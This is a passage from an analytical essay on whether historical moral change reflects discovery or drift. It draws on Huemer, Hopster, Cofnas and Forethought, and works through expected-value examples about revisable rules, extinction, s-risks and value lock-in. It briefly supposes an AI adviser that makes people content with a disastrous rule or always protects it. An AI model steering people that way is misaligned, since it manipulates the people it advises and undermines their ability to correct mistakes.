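He cites estimates that other people caused 10 to 30 per cent of deaths in primitive societies. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Women began to win the vote in many countries around 1920. Aristotle thought a war to capture slaves could be just, but every country has now outlawed slavery.

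Some of these figures measure conduct rather than attitudes, and murder rates can fall because of better policing. Huemer accepts that many factors contributed, but thinks attitudes also changed. In 1804, the sitting vice-president of the United States killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks. Such a duel would be unthinkable among respected politicians today.

Huemer argues that this history is not a random walk, because the changes on separate issues fit a single coherent outlook, have gone the same way for centuries, and have reached nearly every society. He also argues that the usual alternative explanations fail. Genes change too slowly to explain why open racism became unacceptable in the United States within decades. Personal wealth and security don't seem to make people liberal, since the aristocrats of the past had both and oppressed everyone else. Industry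 may have made slavery unprofitable, but that explanation would make it a coincidence that torture, war and the exclusion of women lost support over the same period.

His own explanation is that people have some ability to recognise moral truths and have slowly overcome the biases that obscured them. He compares this with the sciences, where early societies held very different beliefs and later ones converged.

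If Huemer is right about the pattern, random drift is a poor model of moral history. But the trend need not be discovery, because a steady trend can have a steady cause unrelated to whether the trend is right. A long trend is compatible with learning, since people who start out wrong and keep getting good evidence will keep moving towards the truth. But ideal learners who could see the trend and expected good reasons to continue it would adopt the expected view at once, as Reflection requires. The people in Huemer's account move slowly because of their biases, so even on his view they fall well short of the correct updating that the option-value model assumes.

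### Wealth, power, conformity and selection

In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) accepts most of Huemer's data and tries to explain it without moral truths that are independent of human minds. He responds to the alleged coincidence by arguing that the changes were connected. Opposition to slavery overlapped with opposition to racism, and the American movements for racial and sexual equality influenced each other through their appeals to rights. Countries also influenced each other through example, negotiation and force. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for instance, came out of bargaining at the United Nations after a war that many countries had experienced together.

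Many of these countries also became richer, healthier and more industrial around the same time. Hopster thinks that societies facing similar problems of cooperation tend to adopt similar norms, so we should expect some moral convergence whether or not there are moral truths to find.

Cofnas (2019) puts more weight on power in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*. Most people dislike being abused and resist when they can. On his account, hunter-gatherers overthrew domineering leaders and established fairly equal societies, agriculture brought back hierarchy, and modern majorities have been slowly undoing it. This makes liberalism partly a return to an older arrangement, which doesn't fit Huemer's view of moral progress as a single long ascent. Cofnas adds that people feel more empathy as life becomes less violent, but he regards empathy as a product of natural selection, not a guide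 to moral truth.

Cofnas also discusses the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's theory that human moral psychology evolved to respond to danger. When outsiders seem likely to bring disease, violence or competition for scarce resources, people limit their moral concern to their own group, and in safer and more prosperous conditions they extend it. Cofnas thinks this is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't explain the improved treatment of women, whom men had never regarded as a dangerous foreign group. If Buchanan and Powell are even partly right, though, the reliability of later judgement depends on how safe and prosperous people are when they judge.

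Conformity can produce agreement without anyone learning anything. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of the Mormon Church. Its president received a revelation against polygamy in 1890, while the church was under heavy federal pressure, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

The same essay points out a selection effect in our view of the past. We judge history by the values it produced, so unsurprisingly it looks to us like progress towards them. If Germany had won the Second World War, people might now hold more authoritarian values and see history as progress towards those.

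There have also been reversals. Hopster mentions Nazi Germany, and says that commitment to human equality has risen and fallen over the past millennia. Forethought adds mass incarceration and factory farming, which did not exist in 1900. Huemer can say that some societies became more biased for a while, but Hopster replies that this does little to explain why they did so when and where they did.

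Huemer and his critics disagree about whether there are mind-independent moral truths that people can know, but an option-value model does not require such truths. Hopster denies that they exist, yet two of the causes he proposes could count as discovery for the assembly. One is experience of which norms and institutions lead to suffering. The other is consistency reasoning, in which people notice that they treat similar cases differently and look for a relevant difference. If the assembly's 0.6 partly reflects uncertainty about what its own principles imply, successors who reason this way can reduce that uncertainty. Even if Huemer's view were true, it would not settle whether a change in values counts as learning, since people could have arrived at correct values for bad reasons.

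So the historical record makes it hard to believe that q is zero, but it doesn't support any precise figure. That may be enough for an assembly with a credence of 0.6 to wait, since it needs only one change in six to be a discovery. An assembly with a credence of 0.9 needs more than three in four, and nothing in this debate would justify that much confidence.

### Observations that would tell discovery from drift

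Agreement among people who started from different positions is evidence of discovery if they reached it independently. Suppose five societies each had a 70 per cent chance of judging the rule correctly, and all five reject it. Today's assembly should lower its credence in the rule from 0.6 to about 0.02 if the societies judged independently, but only to about 0.39 if four of them copied the first.

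Much of the convergence Huemer describes is closer to the second case. Common causes weaken the evidence in the same way, because societies that all industrialised may have come to agree for that reason alone. The best evidence would come from societies that had different economies and little contact with each other but moved towards the same view. Few such societies are left to study.

Another sign of discovery is that people's views respond to reasons. The change should be stronger where the arguments are better, and should weaken if someone refutes a premise it depended on. A change that comes from drift or pressure should instead follow fashion or interest, whatever happens to the arguments.

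The abolition of slavery gives mixed evidence. Hopster, drawing on work by Nigel Pleasants, says that people had questioned the morality of slavery well before the abolitionist movement grew. The movement succeeded only after wage labour offered a competitive alternative. This suggests that people could recognise the reasons against slavery but didn't act on them until it became cheaper to do so.

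Animals are a useful test of whether moral opinion depends on the power of the victims, because they can't protest or vote. Cofnas notes that concern for their welfare has grown anyway, so opinion seems to have responded to something else. But people also eat far more meat than they used to, and Forethought says that conditions for farmed animals have worsened. Conduct has mostly followed appetite and price, so for the assembly, r has to measure what its successors do, whatever they think of the rule.

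The assembly would learn most from knowing whether it would accept the change if it had its successors' information. We can't ask past people whether they would accept a later change, but we can check whether the arguments for it start from premises they already held. Hopster uses an example from the philosopher Victor Kumar, in which a dog owner who eats meat condemns dog fighting. A friend asks him how factory farming differs. If he can't find a relevant difference and changes his mind about farming, his earlier self has some reason to accept the result.

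It isn't a conclusive reason, because he could also restore consistency by deciding that dog fighting is acceptable. Hopster concedes that consistency has sometimes led societies to exclude more people. The later view also isn't necessarily drift just because the earlier party isn't persuaded. Forethought asks the reader to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest might need years of instruction to follow the argument, and that instruction might change his values as well as inform him.

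### Leaving the largest decisions to later people

The same questions come up in a debate about human extinction. Extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives, later people can still decide against projects such as settling other planets. The optimistic argument is that we should therefore keep humanity going even if we are unsure whether its future will be good, because our descendants will know more than we do when they decide whether expansion would do more harm than good.

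Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept part of this. They expect later people to know more, reason better and coordinate better than we do, and in many futures perhaps also to have better values and be less selfish. But to give up space settlement for moral reasons, those people would have to be good enough in all of these respects at once, and a little progress in each would not suffice. They would have to resist strong economic incentives and stop every group from settling space.

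Their main objection is that most futures where people could make this decision well don't need it. They illustrate this with invented numbers. In their example, well-meaning people and indifferent people are equally likely to control the future. Independently, the correct moral view is equally likely to be balanced or "disvalue-focused", meaning that it gives much more weight to preventing bad things than to creating good ones.

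| Value of settling space | Indifferent people in control | Well-meaning people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused view is correct | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide to stop |
| Balanced view is correct | −5 | 100 |

Without the option to stop, the average of the four outcomes is −3.75. Well-meaning people would stop in the one case where they find that settlement is bad, which raises the average to −1.25 and makes the option worth 2.5. If indifferent people would also stop whenever settlement was bad, the average would be 25 and the option would be worth 28.75. Although half of the possible deciders are willing to correct a mistake, they achieve only about 9 per cent of the possible gain.

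Now suppose that the willingness to stop did not depend on how bad the future was, and that each of the three bad outcomes had a 50% chance of correction. The average would then be about 10.6. On these numbers, a future with people in it is better than an empty universe, valued at 0, if good deciders are spread evenly across the possible futures, but worse if they exist only in futures that are already going fairly well.

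The option also makes little difference to how likely well-meaning control must be for the average to be positive. The probability must be above 0.54 without the option and above 0.51 with it, so the result depends far more on who will be in charge than on whether they can change their minds.

The forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes the same objection about s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). People in a terrible future are unlikely to have both the ability and the motivation to reflect carefully and agree to end it. If they had both, their future probably would not be so terrible. The post quotes Lukas Gloor as saying that if thoughtful altruists end up in control, they will already have averted most bad futures. The greater danger is that events pass a point of no return before such people have any control. The post also quotes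 Anthony DiGiovanni's warning that civilisations which spread across space before reflecting together may be too far apart to coordinate afterwards.

Neither work concludes that extinction would be welcome. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think efforts to prevent it are good in expectation on most of the moral views they consider, mainly for other reasons, such as the peace and cooperation these efforts also promote. The post recommends some work on making the future better if humanity survives.

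Gloor also thinks option value still matters to some degree, for example because later people may find considerations that change how we should think about the risks of suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that the option is worth more to someone whose doubts about the future are mainly moral. Someone who trusts later people but doesn't know which moral view is correct could gain a lot by letting them find out, whereas there is nothing to gain from deferring to later people for someone who fears they won't be altruistic.

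### Why average reliability can mislead

The same effect appears in the running example if wrong rules differ in how bad they are. Suppose there is still a 0.6 chance that the rule is right and worth +10, but now a 0.3 chance that it is mildly wrong and worth −2, and a 0.1 chance that it is disastrous and worth −34. A wrong rule is still worth −10 on average, and permanence is still worth 2.

| Later people | Average reliability | Value of a revisable rule |
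|---|---|---|
| Their mistakes are equally likely in every case | 0.90 | 5 |
| They fail only when the rule is disastrous | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| They never miss a disaster, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other cases | 0.75 | 4.2 |

Successors who are right 90 per cent of the time but always miss disasters are worth no more than successors who are right 66 per cent of the time in every kind of case. Successors who reliably notice disasters are much better, even if they are right only 75 per cent of the time.

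An assembly has reasons to expect the unfavourable pattern. A disastrous rule may put its beneficiaries in charge of revising it or prevent its victims from speaking. It may also make people poor and frightened, and if Buchanan and Powell are right, frightened people care less about outsiders. The rule would then weaken people's judgement when they most needed it. An AI adviser that makes people content with the rule would have a similar effect.

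Failing to repeal the rule never makes a revisable rule worse than a permanent one here, just as with an AI adviser that always protects the rule. Extinction is different because the alternative to keeping the options open is an empty universe rather than a bad future that nobody can change. People who survive may cause harm that extinction would have prevented. One commenter on the forum post says that option value also entails "option disvalue". The assembly would face the same risk if its alternative were to have no rule at all. If the loss from a disaster were 70 instead of 34 and later people always missed disasters, a revisable rule would be worth 6 − 7 = −1, which is worse than having no rule.

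### Convergence and lock-in

These calculations would be less worrying if later people were bound to reach the right view eventually. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) discusses Nick Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. If so, successors would only need to start out good enough to move towards that path over time.

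Forethought doubts this. A stable dictator might learn what is right and not care. If he expected moral beliefs to change what he wanted, he might decide never to learn. People who know that an argument would change how they use their resources can avoid hearing it, or commit the resources in advance so that a later change of mind has no effect. The people whom the argument would change most may have the strongest motive to avoid it, which would be another way for bad outcomes to coincide with bad deciders.

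More time for thought would not necessarily bring people closer together either. Forethought's 2025 essay compares moral reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who start at the same place are still close after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People may agree today only because nobody has reflected very far. The essay accepts that much moral disagreement may rest on factual and logical errors, and that very capable AI could remove many of them. But people could still differ in their starting intuitions, how much weight they give to consistency, and whether they want to act on the result of their reflection.

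The walk helps correct the assumption that more reflection means a higher r, although it is an analogy and not a measurement. The analogy is strongest if values depend on what each person would want on reflection, because the walkers then need not share a destination.

Forethought is more hopeful about bargaining. People who care about different things might divide resources so that each group gets most of what it wants, with one group taking the Milky Way, for instance, and another the more distant galaxies. A minority with the right values could then achieve a great deal even if the majority's moral judgement were unreliable. This works only if the minority still has something to bargain with and nobody has already settled the matter by force or threats.

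*Beyond Existential Risk* therefore focuses particularly on moments of lock-in, when values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent. It predicts that some of these moments will come within our lifetimes, such as when people create artificial general intelligence, decide on the rights of digital beings or divide up resources in space. In one of its examples, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable, partly by reducing moral diversity. If a future without that government would be worth 100 provided humanity survived, forming the government lowers the expected value from 99 to 95.

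The essay suggests either delaying such moments or improving the conditions under which people decide, for example by spreading power more widely and encouraging moral reflection beforehand. One of its proposals for delay is that major treaties and international laws should lapse unless people explicitly renew them. Such a clause can help when people are unable to correct a disaster, but not when they are unwilling to.

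Suppose that in half of the disastrous cases the later assembly is too divided to repeal the rule, and in the other half it wants to keep it. If a clause makes the rule lapse unless the assembly votes to renew it, the rule no longer survives because the assembly is divided, and the value of revisability rises from 2.6 to 4.3. Right rules may also lapse through neglect or deadlock, but in this example the clause is worth having as long as fewer than about 28 per cent of them would lapse this way.
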